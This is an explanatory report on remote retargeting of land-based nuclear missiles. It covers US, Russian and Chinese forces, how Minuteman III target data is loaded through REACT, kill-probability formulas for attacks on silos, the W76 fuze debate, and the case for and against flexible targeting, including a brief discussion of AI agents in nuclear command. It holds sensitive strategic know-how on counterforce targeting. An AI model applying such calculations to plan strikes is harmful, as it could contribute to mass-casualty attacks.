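# Automated Retargeting of Land-Based Nuclear Missiles and the Problem of Verifying It

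## Land-based nuclear missiles and the chain of command over them

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to a target more than 5,500 kilometers away. Russia and China deploy land-based ICBMs both in underground silos and on heavy trucks, while the United States deploys them only in silos. Each missile stores settings that affect what it does if launched, such as the target, the height at which the warhead explodes and the timing of the launch. Retargeting means replacing the target data, which a crew in a distant control post can do over a communications link. It leaves no mark that a satellite or a visitor to the silo could see.

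The motors of an ICBM burn for only the first few minutes of flight. The warhead then coasts through space and falls, and no one can recall or redirect it. It goes to the target the missile held when it left the silo. A missile fired from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The three largest forces

The most detailed public counts come from a team at the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington that works from official statements and satellite images. For the United States, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, count 400 Minuteman III missiles, each with one warhead, and 450 silos. The Air Force keeps the 50 empty silos ready to take stored missiles. The force has three wings, each with three squadrons. Each squadron has 50 silos and five launch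 control centers, the underground posts from which crews monitor, retarget and, if ordered, launch the missiles. That makes 45 launch control centers in total. The Air Force plans to replace Minuteman with a new missile, Sentinel, and to build only 24 new launch centers for it, so one center may eventually run 18 or 19 silos instead of ten.

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia had about 324 nuclear-armed ICBMs in March 2026. Many of these missiles carry several warheads, and the force could carry up to 1,092 warheads. It consists of 12 divisions with about 41 regiments, and launch control centers run each regiment. One regiment has missiles that carry no nuclear warheads and apparently serve as a backup way to transmit launch codes. Russia has given the United States no treaty data on its forces since September 2022, so the estimate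 now relies heavily on satellite images.

China's land-based missiles are harder to count. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, list 475 ICBM launchers and estimate that over 300 of them may have missiles. The launchers include 320 new silos in three fields in the northern deserts. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of these silos. Kristensen and Korda's team found no widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies, but acknowledges that it could have happened unobserved.

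China also keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) assigns 409 warheads to the country's ICBMs but estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 Chinese warheads are on missiles of any kind. So for now, changing a missile's settings matters less in China than in Russia or the United States, because someone would first have to fit warheads to most of the missiles. That would change if China armed its new silos in peacetime.

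### From the president to the crew

In the United States only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. If warning sensors reported an attack, the order would travel in roughly these steps, which follow the Congressional Research Service's account up to the point where the order reaches the military:

1. The president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the country's top military commanders, who describe the attack and the options.
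2. The president picks a prepared war plan from a book that a military aide carries in a satchel. If there is time, the president can instead ask Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, to draw up another.
3. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and gives the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command.
4. Strategic Command sends an emergency action message, a coded instruction, to the crews.
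5. The crews check that the message is valid and launch the missiles that the plan calls for.

Neither Congress nor the military can overrule a president's order to launch nuclear weapons. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would more often lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal.

In Russia, a launch order from President Putin needs the agreement of either the defense minister or the chief of the General Staff, according to Kristensen and colleagues. In China, launch authority lies with the Central Military Commission, the country's highest military body. Analysts cited by Kristensen and colleagues describe six stages of alert in China. At the fifth, launch units receive a preparatory order with precise timing and instructions, and the launch order comes only at the sixth.

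### Choosing, loading and launching

The steps above end in a launch. Two other acts must take place before the launch, usually in peacetime and without the president present.

US planners choose targets under written guidance from the president and set them out in a standing war plan. The current one, OPLAN 8010-12, is a family of plans against Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. It took effect in 2012, and the military has updated it several times since, with a large revision in April 2019. Planners may also have to choose targets quickly if a president asks for an option that is not in the plan.

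Someone then has to load the chosen target data into the missiles. Korda and White (2021), in *The U.S. Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Force*, record that a 1996 upgrade made it possible to retarget the entire Minuteman fleet in under ten hours. Hardware changes are far slower. Refilling the 50 empty US silos would take several years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

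Launching rightly gets the most attention of the three acts, because it is the only one that kills people and it cannot be undone. But a launch order points to an existing plan without repeating the other two acts, and the plan works only if the missiles hold the data the planners intended. A president can therefore fully control whether missiles fly and still depend on other people, or on software, for where they go.

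### The command system and its two demands

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems through which leaders control nuclear forces. The US version includes warning satellites, radars, command posts on the ground and in aircraft, and the cables and radio links between them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems. These accumulated over decades, without an overall design, through programs that different parts of the military ran for their own purposes.

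The Pentagon assigns five functions to NC3, which Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, set out one by one:

- Situation monitoring is the collection and assessment of information about friendly and hostile forces and about events of interest.
- Planning is the writing and revising of plans for the use of nuclear weapons.
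- Decision-making is the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving the weapons.
- Force direction is the carrying out of decisions to execute, terminate or disable, including the prevention of unauthorized use.
- Force management is the assignment, training, deployment and upkeep of the forces, so that they stay ready.

Choosing targets clearly belongs to planning, and launching belongs to force direction, but none of the five definitions mentions loading target data. Loading target data falls somewhere between planning and force management, as a kind of upkeep, which may be partly why it gets so little attention in public debate.

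The whole system must meet two requirements, which officials call "always/never". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even in the middle of an attack. They must never launch or explode without that order, whether by accident or because someone acts alone. These requirements conflict, because a lock that stops an unauthorized launch can also delay an ordered one. The military at least tries to measure how well it meets the "always" requirement. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines a Strategic Command instruction that defines a reliability figure for crews, which is the likelihood that they will receive a valid message and complete every action it requires.

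Cortino and Murphy state both demands in terms of launch and detonation, so a missile with the wrong target violates neither while it sits in its silo. The error would matter only after a valid launch order, when every safeguard against unauthorized launch had already worked as intended.

### Why silos create pressure to launch early

A silo cannot move, and an opponent with satellites knows where it is. An attacker with enough accurate warheads could hope to destroy many ICBMs on the ground. Strategists call targeting an opponent's nuclear forces, rather than its cities or industry, counterforce. A state that fears such an attack has a reason to fire its silo missiles after its sensors detect incoming warheads but before they land, which is usually called launch on warning or launch under attack.

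A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the US, and missiles from submarines near the US coast could arrive in about half that time. Detecting the attack, holding the conference and transmitting orders all use up part of the flight time. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think a president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

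Critics of prompt launch point to the false warnings of attack that the United States received several times during the Cold War. If a president had acted on one of them within those 30 minutes, the result would have been an accidental nuclear war. Defenders answer that a president can always choose to wait and would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack. They think that having the choice between a prompt and a delayed response strengthens deterrence. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* says that ICBMs are the most promptly responsive part of the US force because they are constantly ready.

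The defenders are right that no rule compels an early launch. The risk of waiting differs by weapon, though. Bombers can take off early in a crisis, and submarines at sea may well survive an attack on US territory, but a president who waits could lose the missiles in the silos. No one can test how strongly this would weigh on a president in a real crisis. In 2013 President Obama directed the Pentagon to reduce the number of circumstances in which it would rely on launch under attack, as Korda and White note, but the option remains.

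Russia keeps its silo missiles ready to launch within minutes, and its published doctrine of 2024 lists reliable data on a ballistic missile attack as one condition for using nuclear weapons. Analysts disagree about China's position. The Pentagon takes China's new silos and warning satellites as signs that it intends to adopt launch on warning, which Chinese texts call "early warning counterstrike". In an exercise in November 2021, a Chinese battalion learned that an enemy strike would hit it in five minutes, and its commander had his troops launch on the spot instead of evacuating. The source for the exercise did not say whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear or conventional. Kristensen and colleagues think the silos and satellites could just as well protect the force against a surprise attack, with no formal change of policy. They add that mobile launchers in tunnels across vast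 mountain areas already guarantee China some retaliation. Such launchers give a country less reason to launch quickly.

### Fixed rules, machine learning and agents

"Automation" covers very different kinds of software, which can go wrong in different ways. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes several. To help distinguish them, suppose a silo goes out of service and another missile has to take over its target.

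A fixed-rule program would look up the replacement in a table that engineers wrote beforehand. The same input always produces the same output, so testers can check the table line by line. The table can still contain errors, but they are repeatable. Missile warning systems already use this kind of software to identify a launch and its path, and human operators then validate the result.

A machine-learning program works from patterns in data. Engineers might train it on thousands of earlier or simulated assignments, and it would then rank the available missiles for a new one. Nobody wrote the rule it follows and often nobody can state it, so testers can only try many cases and hope that the real one resembles them.

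An AI agent is given a goal and works out the steps itself. An operator might tell it to keep every important target covered, and the agent would search databases and run other programs to do so. If its permissions allowed, it could also send the new target data to the missiles. Testers would have to check its sequence of actions as well as its final answer.

In practice, the labels are used more loosely than this. Mishra and Reiner class expert systems, which imitate the judgment of specialists, as deterministic, but elsewhere write that such systems use machine learning and improve with experience. Each product therefore has to be judged by what it does. Software that selects, prepares or loads changes to missiles is an automated controller, whichever method it uses.

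Mishra and Reiner describe the AI used in NC3 so far as narrow, meaning that it does one bounded task, and they note that security planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning they can follow and check. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, sketch a more ambitious use under discussion, "adaptive targeting", in which AI would update and re-rank targets as new intelligence came in. US Strategic Command has promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use.

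Other states would have trouble telling how far a government had automated the targeting of its missiles. Arms control verification, which checks whether a state keeps to the limits it has accepted, relies on exchanged data, on-site inspections and national technical means (a state's own satellites and other remote sensors). These methods suit objects that can be seen and counted, not target data. A government could let an automated controller choose and load targets, keep the launch decision with people, and still truthfully say that humans control its nuclear weapons.

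## How a missile's target and settings are changed from a distance

The Air Force retargets a Minuteman III by replacing a set of constants in its guidance computer. These constants steer the missile from one particular silo to one particular target, so two missiles aimed at the same place need different ones. The fullest public description of how the Air Force produces and delivers them is Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures*, an instruction dated 22 April 2026. The command runs the country's ICBMs and bombers, and its missile units must follow the instruction.

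### From a message to new target data

The guidance computer holds four sets of target data, and each set amounts to one mission. Once the sets hold valid data, new data addressed to any one of them can replace its contents. A change from a distance goes through these steps:

1. Higher headquarters sends the launch control center a force direction message, which carries targeting data. The message travels over a ground network or through military satellites.
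2. The data passes directly into the part of the center's console that controls the missiles.
3. A targeting program in the center simulates the missile's flight and works out the constants for that silo and that target.
4. The center encodes the constants and transmits them to the silo. The Air Force calls this transfer a Remote Data Change.
5. The guidance computer stores the constants, and the flight program uses them if the missile ever launches.

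The simulation in the third step uses the target's coordinates, the surveyed position of the silo, the strength of gravity around it, the mass of the missile and its payload, and average winds and air densities over the target area. Most of this data is already in the center when the message arrives. The 625th Strategic Operations Squadron, which verifies all ICBM targeting, produces the main databases and sends them to the missile bases on compact discs. Two people must guard the discs together on the way.

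Crews can therefore retarget quickly only where someone has prepared the background data. *Nuclear Futures* (Kristensen, 1998) reports that a March 1992 Strategic Command study found that key technologies for processing target data did not work south of the equator. Engineers had typically set up the hardware and software for the Northern Hemisphere, where the Soviet Union and China were. The study recommended that the command develop worldwide coverage by the late 1990s.

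Crews also retarget missiles for routine reasons. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, a history on an enthusiasts' website, says that the wing in Wyoming once had to retarget up to 22 missiles a month because of guidance system maintenance. A retargeting command on the network therefore does not by itself indicate a crisis.

### Fuzing, timing and the prepared plan

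The same data package includes information about the missile's path and the fuzing of the reentry vehicle, the cone that protects the warhead as it falls through the atmosphere. Fuzing determines where the warhead explodes. A burst high in the air spreads blast damage over a wide area, while a burst at or near the ground is better suited to destroying a silo or bunker. Changing the fuzing can therefore change what a strike is suited to do, even if the coordinates stay the same.

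Each missile also holds execution plan data, which sets out its options in the war plan and the timing of its launch. Timing matters because warheads that arrive close together can destroy one another. A second program in the control center combines the plan database with data for the squadron and calculates separate constants for each missile. The center then sends these constants to the silos remotely, well before anyone orders a launch.

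The plan data takes effect only when the missile receives a preparatory launch command (PLC-A). Crews send this command after they receive a valid launch order and before they turn the launch switches. The plan database lists the attack options that each PLC-A number stands for, so the command can be brief during an attack. Crews can also use the database to look up which options the characters in a launch order refer to.

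The instruction mentions an annual version of this database that the 625th Squadron builds for all the missile bases, so at least one kind of force-wide change is scheduled. The database covers two revisions of the plan, presumably so that the force can move from one to the next without waiting for new discs.

### What a team must still carry to the silo

Some settings are loaded from a disc instead of being changed remotely. The instruction describes a separate database for each launch site, with its location, its gravity values and several timers. This database arrives at the missile base on the squadron's discs, and the base copies it to a load disc for the missile's guidance system. One timer concerns the "single vote", a backup that lets one control center launch alone, although a launch normally needs commands from two. Other timers control when an airborne command post can take over.

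Teams also load secret codes into the missiles by hand. Capt. Kevin Drumm, who ran codes operations in one of the support squadrons, told Air Force Global Strike Command that teams use a portable device to load cryptographic data into the guidance system during the annual code change. With the older equipment, preparing a load took about 45 minutes and loading it at the silo took about 30. At that rate, loading 400 missiles would take about 200 hours of team time, not counting preparation or driving.

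The slow route therefore carries the codes and timers that help prevent an unauthorized launch, and the fast route carries the targets. The instruction gives no reason for this division, but the division fits the priorities of the "always/never" rule, which concerns launch and detonation. The slow route is also easier to see, since a satellite might spot a truck at a silo.

### From tapes to the REACT console

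The first Minuteman missiles could not be retargeted from a distance. Crews had to turn the missile itself in its silo to line it up with a new target, according to *ICBM Command and Control*, written around 2006 by Adkins, an Air Force major who worked on future ICBM technology. The missile's computer also needed a new tape, which headquarters in Omaha prepared. A team drove it to the silo and swapped it for the old one. This was tolerable while the war plan consisted of one large strike on cities and other targets that could not move.

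In the 1970s, US strategy began to require missiles that could cover many different targets. The Air Force had already built a more capable computer into Minuteman II, and in 1973 it began installing a new control system, the Command Data Buffer. With it, headquarters could send new coordinates to a missile base or directly to a launch crew. A computer then calculated the new path and transmitted it to the missile, so no one had to visit the silo.

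A remote link also opened a new way to sabotage a missile, so engineers encrypted the traffic between the launch control centers and the silos and had a second center continually check the data while the first transmitted it. If the two centers' data do not match, the transfer aborts and the crews have to find out why. This check catches data that someone alters on the way or sends from one center without the other. It protects less well against a wrong target that both centers received from the same source.

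Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles, issued the requirement that led to the next system, Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT), in August 1986. The command wanted crews to react faster and worried about the growing number of Soviet missiles on trucks and trains. Its crews were also overworked, because each new radio or computer had added another rack of equipment to the control center. REACT put nearly everything on one console, where two officers sit side by side. One half of the system processes incoming messages and passes instructions to the other half, which controls the missiles. The Air Force finished installing it in July 1996 for roughly $640 million.

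By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, but planners had found other reasons to want fast retargeting. Kristensen says they expected to have fewer warheads and a wider range of possible targets, including sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, so they wanted to be able to re-aim warheads quickly from one region to another. One research program aimed to allow retargeting against up to 1,000 movable targets a day. Korda and White note that the Air Force presented REACT mainly as a way to reduce crew fatigue, and argue that REACT also entrenched the idea of nuclear weapons as flexible tools for fighting a war.

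*Rapid Execution And Combat Targeting System*, another enthusiasts' page, goes further and compares the missiles after REACT was introduced to artillery that gunners shift from one target to the next. This overstates what the system can do. REACT can give a missile the latest known position of a mobile launcher, but the launcher can drive away while the warhead is in flight.

### How fast the whole force could change

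Published retargeting times differ greatly between generations of equipment. The figures below for tapes, the Command Data Buffer and stored targets come from Nuclear Companion. For REACT, the time for one missile comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, and the time for the whole force comes from Korda and White.

| Method | One missile | Whole force |
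|---|---|---|
| New tape in each silo | 16 to 24 hours | 45 days |
| Command Data Buffer | 25 minutes | 20.5 hours |
| REACT | A few minutes | Under 10 hours |
| Switch to a target set already in the missile | Seconds | No figure |

The force had 500 Minuteman III missiles when REACT was new. Retargeting all of them in ten hours means an average of one every 72 seconds. But the missiles belonged to ten squadrons of 50, each with its own cable network, and the squadrons could work in parallel. Each squadron would average one missile every 12 minutes. If its five control centers shared the work equally, each would change one missile an hour.

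The older figures follow the same pattern. Under the Command Data Buffer, a squadron could change only one missile at a time because the computers of the 1970s could not handle more. At 25 minutes each, a squadron's fifty missiles took 20.8 hours, almost exactly the published time for the entire force. The two times match because the squadrons worked in parallel, so adding more squadrons would not have increased the total.

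The REACT figures are harder to reconcile. If a complete change took three minutes, a squadron working on one missile at a time would finish in two and a half hours. The most likely explanation is that "a few minutes" covers only part of the job, such as the calculation, and that other steps take up the rest of the time. The Federation of American Scientists uses that figure for "tasks" that used to take thirty or forty minutes, which is longer than the 25 minutes Nuclear Companion gives for the whole change.

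According to Adkins, REACT automated the consoles but did not upgrade the network they use. Its buried copper cables date from the early 1960s and carry 1.3 kilobits per second, so a page of plain text takes about 12 seconds to send. Encryption slows the traffic further. Every center and silo that receives a command also repeats it to the others, which helps the network survive damage but means that the whole squadron shares the same limited capacity.

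An outsider cannot tell whether the cable limits how fast a missile can be retargeted without knowing the size of a set of target constants. In 12 minutes, a line of 1.3 kilobits per second can carry at most about 117 kilobytes. If a set is much smaller than that, the delay must come mainly from something else, perhaps the flight simulation, the second center's check or the crew's own work.

The ten-hour figure is also thirty years old. Today's 400 missiles are divided among nine squadrons, about 44 missiles each, and at 12 minutes a missile each squadron would need just under nine hours. Korda and White say an upgrade completed in 2006 cut the retargeting time again, but they give no figure. The April 2026 instruction gives no times. Ten hours is best treated as an upper limit on the time the present system needs for entirely new targets.

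A missile that already holds four target sets can switch between them in seconds, because the center has nothing to calculate and little to send. If planners had loaded alternative targets in advance, a force-wide change could take far less than ten hours. In 1994, Russia and the United States agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other in peacetime, but Kristensen noted that target data could be returned to the missiles within minutes.

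### What Sentinel could change

At present no single control center can reach the whole force. A crew can monitor and command any of the 50 silos in its own squadron, but it has no cable to silos in other squadrons. A force-wide change has to pass through nine separate networks, with crews at work in each. The old cables slow down both mistaken and intended changes, although nobody designed them to do so.

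A replacement would probably weaken this barrier. In 2005 the Air Force completed a study of what might follow Minuteman III, and Adkins summarizes its options for the command network:

- Engineers could upgrade the existing cable to more than 256 kilobits per second, about 200 times its present speed. They would have to dig up long stretches of it to install amplifiers.
- Fiber-optic cable could carry new target data to an entire wing in fractions of a second. It could also reduce the number of control centers in a squadron from five to one.
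- Radio or satellite links would avoid most of the digging, but commercial radio equipment would struggle to survive nuclear explosions, and rain weakens the satellite signals.

Adkins expected that any of these might let a crew command every missile in its wing, or perhaps in the whole country. The main obstacle was money. The three missile wings have 32,443 miles of buried cable, much of it under private farms and ranches, and a 1999 estimate put the cost of replacing it at around $2 billion.

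The study concerned a "Minuteman IV" that the Air Force never deployed, so these options are not specifications for Sentinel. "Fractions of a second" refers only to transmission time. People or computers would still have to choose the targets, calculate the constants and check them. But like the options in the study, Sentinel's planned layout would reduce the number of people who handle a change, because it has roughly half as many launch centers.

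Sentinel's schedule is uncertain. In March 2010 Strategic Command called for work on a new ICBM to start immediately so that the missile could be ready around 2030. The estimated price of developing and buying Sentinel was once about $100 billion, and Korda and White report that it has since risen enough to call the program's future into question. The April instruction makes one office responsible for the targeting software of "advanced missile systems", but its technical chapter covers only Minuteman. For now, a force-wide change of targets or settings in the United States would be sent over cables from the 1960s.

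### Russia and China

Russia may keep no target data in its missiles. In a system with a "zero flight task", a missile stands ready without a target and receives one just before launch. Pavel Felgenhauer, then defense editor of the Russian newspaper Segodnya, wrote in *Strategic Detargeting* (The Moscow Times, 1994) that all of Russia's strategic weapons "would seem" to work this way, receiving their targeting information with the launch signal.

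He argued from history that American planners could prepare for war with one main opponent and fix their targets in advance, while Soviet planners had to prepare for war with the United States, Britain, France and China, in any combination and at different levels of intensity. Soviet planners therefore needed many alternative plans, so it made sense to choose the target last.

Felgenhauer's argument is plausible, but it is weak evidence. His phrase "would seem" shows that he was inferring, and he cites no document or official. He was also partly wrong about the United States. He believed that changing Minuteman III's fixed targets would take a while, but crews had been able to change them remotely for some twenty years and could switch to stored targets in seconds. Even if he was right about the Russian missiles of 1994, Russia has since replaced most of them.

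If Russian missiles do work as he described, retargeting the force in peacetime would mean changing plans in the command system, without sending anything to the missiles or leaving anything to find in their guidance computers. A corrupted plan would reach a missile only with the launch order, when there would be little time left to notice it. The American arrangement gives crews and the 625th Squadron a chance to find errors before a launch order, but it also leaves live target data in the missiles for years.

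Even less is public about China. The best clue is the preparatory order that launch units receive at the fifth alert stage, which suggests that at least some settings reach the missiles late. It is unclear whether those settings include target data, or whether that data comes over a remote link or from a technician at the launcher. The method may also differ between mobile launchers and silos. A mobile launcher's crew works beside its missile and could load a target on the spot, while the new desert silos would be much easier to manage with some form of remote control.

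## What a change across the whole force does to the other side's security

Retargeting a whole force can shift its missiles from threatening an opponent's army bases and factories to threatening the opponent's own missiles. Only the stored targeting data has to change, so the opponent's security depends partly on something it cannot see. A short formula roughly measures how much this data matters.

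### From a target list to a threat against silos

*United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985) divides counterforce targets into "soft" and "hard" ones. Airfields, naval bases and radars are soft targets on the surface. Missiles in silos are hard, so a warhead has to explode very close to them to destroy them. They are also "time urgent", because an attacker gains nothing by hitting a silo after its missile has launched.

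Whether a warhead can destroy a silo depends on the warhead's accuracy and yield and on how much blast pressure the silo can withstand. In Leitenberg's example, a missile of moderate accuracy and yield may threaten a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch (psi), but probably not one built for 2,000. Analysts combine these factors into a kill probability, p, the chance that one warhead destroys one silo.

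If an attacker aims n warheads at a silo, and each independently has a chance p of destroying it, the silo survives only if all of them fail. The chance of that is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of destruction is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p = 0.8, one warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo, and two have a 96 percent chance.

In a hypothetical case, one state has 400 single-warhead missiles and its opponent has 300 missile silos. The table gives the average number of silos that would survive.

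| Targets loaded into the 400 missiles | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No silos | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| One warhead for each silo, 100 missiles spare | 150 | 60 | 30 |
| One for each silo, plus a second for 100 of them | 125 | 44 | 21 |

At p = 0.8, the first target list leaves all 300 silos standing. The second leaves a fifth of them, or 60. The third leaves 44, made up of 4 of the doubly targeted silos and 40 of the other 200. Without building or moving anything, the state has gone from a posture that spares its opponent's silos to one that would destroy 85 percent of them.

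A higher kill probability helps this attacker more than the spare missiles do. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the number of survivors from 60 to 30, while the extra 100 warheads cut it only to 44.

A real attack would probably destroy fewer silos than the formula predicts. Two warheads aimed at one silo are not independent, because the first explosion can wreck the second warhead as it arrives. If the second warhead never helped at all, 60 silos would survive instead of 44. The value of p must also account for missiles that fail. *The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975), a once-secret study for the Air Force, put the reliability of Minuteman III at 0.85. At that reliability, a warhead that arrived would need a 94 percent chance of destroying its silo to give an overall p of 0.8.

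No state has ever launched hundreds of ICBMs in one attack, so planners cannot check these numbers against experience. Leitenberg thought most published estimates of a Soviet attack on American silos greatly exaggerated the losses, because analysts simplified too much and ignored the main uncertainties. He thought the results of an American strike on Soviet silos were just as unclear. The calculation also assumes that the opponent does not launch its missiles before the warheads land.

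### How fuzing changes the odds

If the missiles in the example were set for high airbursts, the state would have to change their fuzing along with their targets.

Accuracy and burst height both affect p. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the warheads land. If r is the greatest distance at which an explosion on the ground destroys the silo, and misses follow the same bell curve in every direction, then p = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²). When r equals the CEP, p is 0.5.

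Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017) argue in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* that a new fuze has greatly raised p for the most common American warhead, the 100-kiloton W76 on Trident submarine missiles. The Navy began receiving the refitted warheads in 2009. Trident's CEP is about 100 meters, roughly the distance within which a W76 detonated on the ground would destroy a silo hardened to 10,000 psi, so with the old fuze about half the warheads would destroy such a silo.

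A 100-kiloton explosion would destroy a silo if it occurred anywhere within a dome-shaped space above the silo. The old fuze exploded the warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead flying slightly too far could pass through the dome and explode beyond it. The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude at 60 to 80 kilometers, before the air has slowed it much. If the warhead is higher than planned, it will overshoot, so the fuze detonates it at a height still inside the dome. Planners also aim slightly beyond the silo, which turns many would-be undershoots into errors the fuze can correct.

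Kristensen and colleagues calculate that the new fuze raises p, the probability that one warhead destroys its target, from 0.5 to about 0.86. Three warheads with the old fuze would reach 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, so one new warhead is nearly as likely to destroy the target as three old ones. This is what they mean when they write that the fuze triples the force's killing power. In 2018 Physics Today described the effect as up to a tripling of the kill probability, which is impossible when p starts at 0.5. Against targets hardened to only 2,000 psi, which Kristensen and colleagues consider far more typical, the new fuze raises p from 0.83 to 0.99.

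In 2017 Russia had 136 silo-based ICBMs, by their count. Aiming two W76 warheads at each would use 272 of the 506 then on submarines. By the formula, about three silos would survive. About ten would survive if missiles failed at the 1975 Minuteman rate and the two warheads aimed at each silo came from different missiles. Postol has since extended the argument in Responsible Statecraft to China's more than 300 new silos and to "roughly 300 silo-based Russian ICBMs". The Russian figure looks too high, since many of Russia's roughly 324 nuclear-armed ICBMs are on trucks rather than in silos.

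The fuze is hardware that no crew could install over a cable, but it increases what a change of targeting data can do. Before 2009, only about 20 percent of American submarine warheads were suited to attacking hard silos, and planners would have had little reason to assign a W76 to one. According to Kristensen and colleagues, all American submarine warheads are now suited to it, so whether they threaten silos depends on their settings.

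The same may become true of land-based missiles. In 2017 the Air Force was working on a new fuze for the W87, the warhead on about half of its Minuteman missiles, and planned to produce it until 2029. Minuteman's CEP is about 160 meters, so by the CEP formula a warhead with p = 0.5 on Trident would have p = 0.24 on Minuteman. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that the new fuze would compensate for the poorer accuracy and make Minuteman about as dangerous to silos as the MX, a more accurate ICBM that the Air Force retired in 2005.

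### What officials and critics replied

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds American warheads, says the refitted W76 "does not provide new military capabilities". Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) contrasts this with Pentagon budget papers that credit the fuze with "an efficient hard target kill capability". Britain's Ministry of Defence, which uses the same fuze, added that the warhead's destructive power had not changed. That may well be true, but Kristensen and colleagues never claimed a larger explosion. They also quote Rear Admiral George Nanos, who ran the Navy's missile program in 1997 and wrote that changing the fuze alone would bring "a significant improvement". Their claim that the new fuze makes the warhead more capable is therefore well supported.

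Its strategic importance is harder to establish. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make a broader version of the argument in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). They estimate that better navigation and guidance raised a submarine warhead's chance of destroying a hard silo from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 90 percent. In a 2018 exchange of letters, the physicist Saperstein replied that neither improvement threatens submarines at sea, which could still retaliate. MIT researchers Carr and MacDonald accepted the point about accuracy but noted that governments have known for decades that silos are vulnerable. Lieber and Press answered that accurate warheads also threaten command posts and the hardened shelters in which many states keep aircraft and mobile missiles.

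Kristensen and colleagues concede much of this. They write that Russian officers already had to expect American ICBMs to destroy their silos, so the fuze would not surprise them. Kristensen and colleagues worry about its effect on Russian views of American intentions. Kristensen (2017), in *Warhead "Super-Fuze" Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force*, predicted that other nuclear states would increasingly see the submarines as first-strike weapons. Calculations of blast and accuracy cannot confirm this prediction because it is about perceptions.

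### The case for flexible retargeting

Flexible targeting gives a president options other than doing nothing or launching everything. The first Minuteman stored one target, while Minuteman II stored eight and could follow up to 100 war plan options. Builder and colleagues describe this change as the end of a single "spasm" response. Supporters argue that an opponent is more likely to believe a threat of limited retaliation because a president might carry it out. According to War on the Rocks, Pentagon officials concluded in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that the president lacked adequate options if deterrence failed in a regional conflict.

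But the officials' remedy was a new submarine warhead and a new sea-launched cruise missile, which does little to show that ICBMs suit limited strikes. Geography may even make ICBMs less suitable. In 1975 Builder and colleagues noted that the Titan II, a larger ICBM since retired, could reach China without crossing Soviet territory. If a limited strike did cross Russia, Russian officers would have only minutes to judge where the warheads were going.

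Retargeting can also keep a retaliating state from wasting warheads on empty silos. Suppose that in the invented case the opponent has already fired half of its 300 missiles, and all of the retaliating state's 400 missiles have survived. Under the old target list, half of the warheads would hit empty silos, and about 22 of the 150 loaded silos would survive. If crews redirected two warheads to each loaded silo, 6 would survive, and 100 warheads would remain in reserve. This works only if satellites show which silos have fired and the crews finish retargeting before the opponent launches the rest of its missiles.

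The third benefit is that a country needs fewer weapons to cover the same targets. A planner who expects 15 percent of missiles to fail, and cannot retarget the rest, might assign two missiles to each of 300 targets, for a total of 600. With fast retargeting, spare missiles could take over only the targets of those that failed, and about 350 would be enough. Better fuzes also reduce the number of warheads needed. A 1994 study by the Defense and Energy departments found that an adjustable fuze would let fewer W76 warheads cover the same Russian targets. But this makes an opponent safer only if the government retires the surplus weapons. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the new fuze freed larger warheads for other missions.

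Lieber and Press add that the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons could deter escalation during a conventional war and protect the United States and its allies if deterrence failed. North Korea is their main example. The argument is strongest when the enemy's arsenal is small, as North Korea's is, because a strike might leave little or nothing to retaliate with.

### The case against it

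*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) defines strategic stability as a condition in which rivals deter each other and neither has a rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. A threat to silos can weaken that stability. In the invented case, an opponent that expects all 300 of its missiles to survive can wait to confirm that an attack is real. If it expects to lose 256 of them, it has a reason to launch on warning or even to strike first.

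Kristensen and colleagues consider this danger greater in Russia, which has about 15 minutes of warning or less. They wrote in 2017 that Russia had no working warning satellites and might have to give lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch. Russia has since had some satellites in orbit, but analyst Pavel Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, reported in December 2025 that they were "not in good shape".

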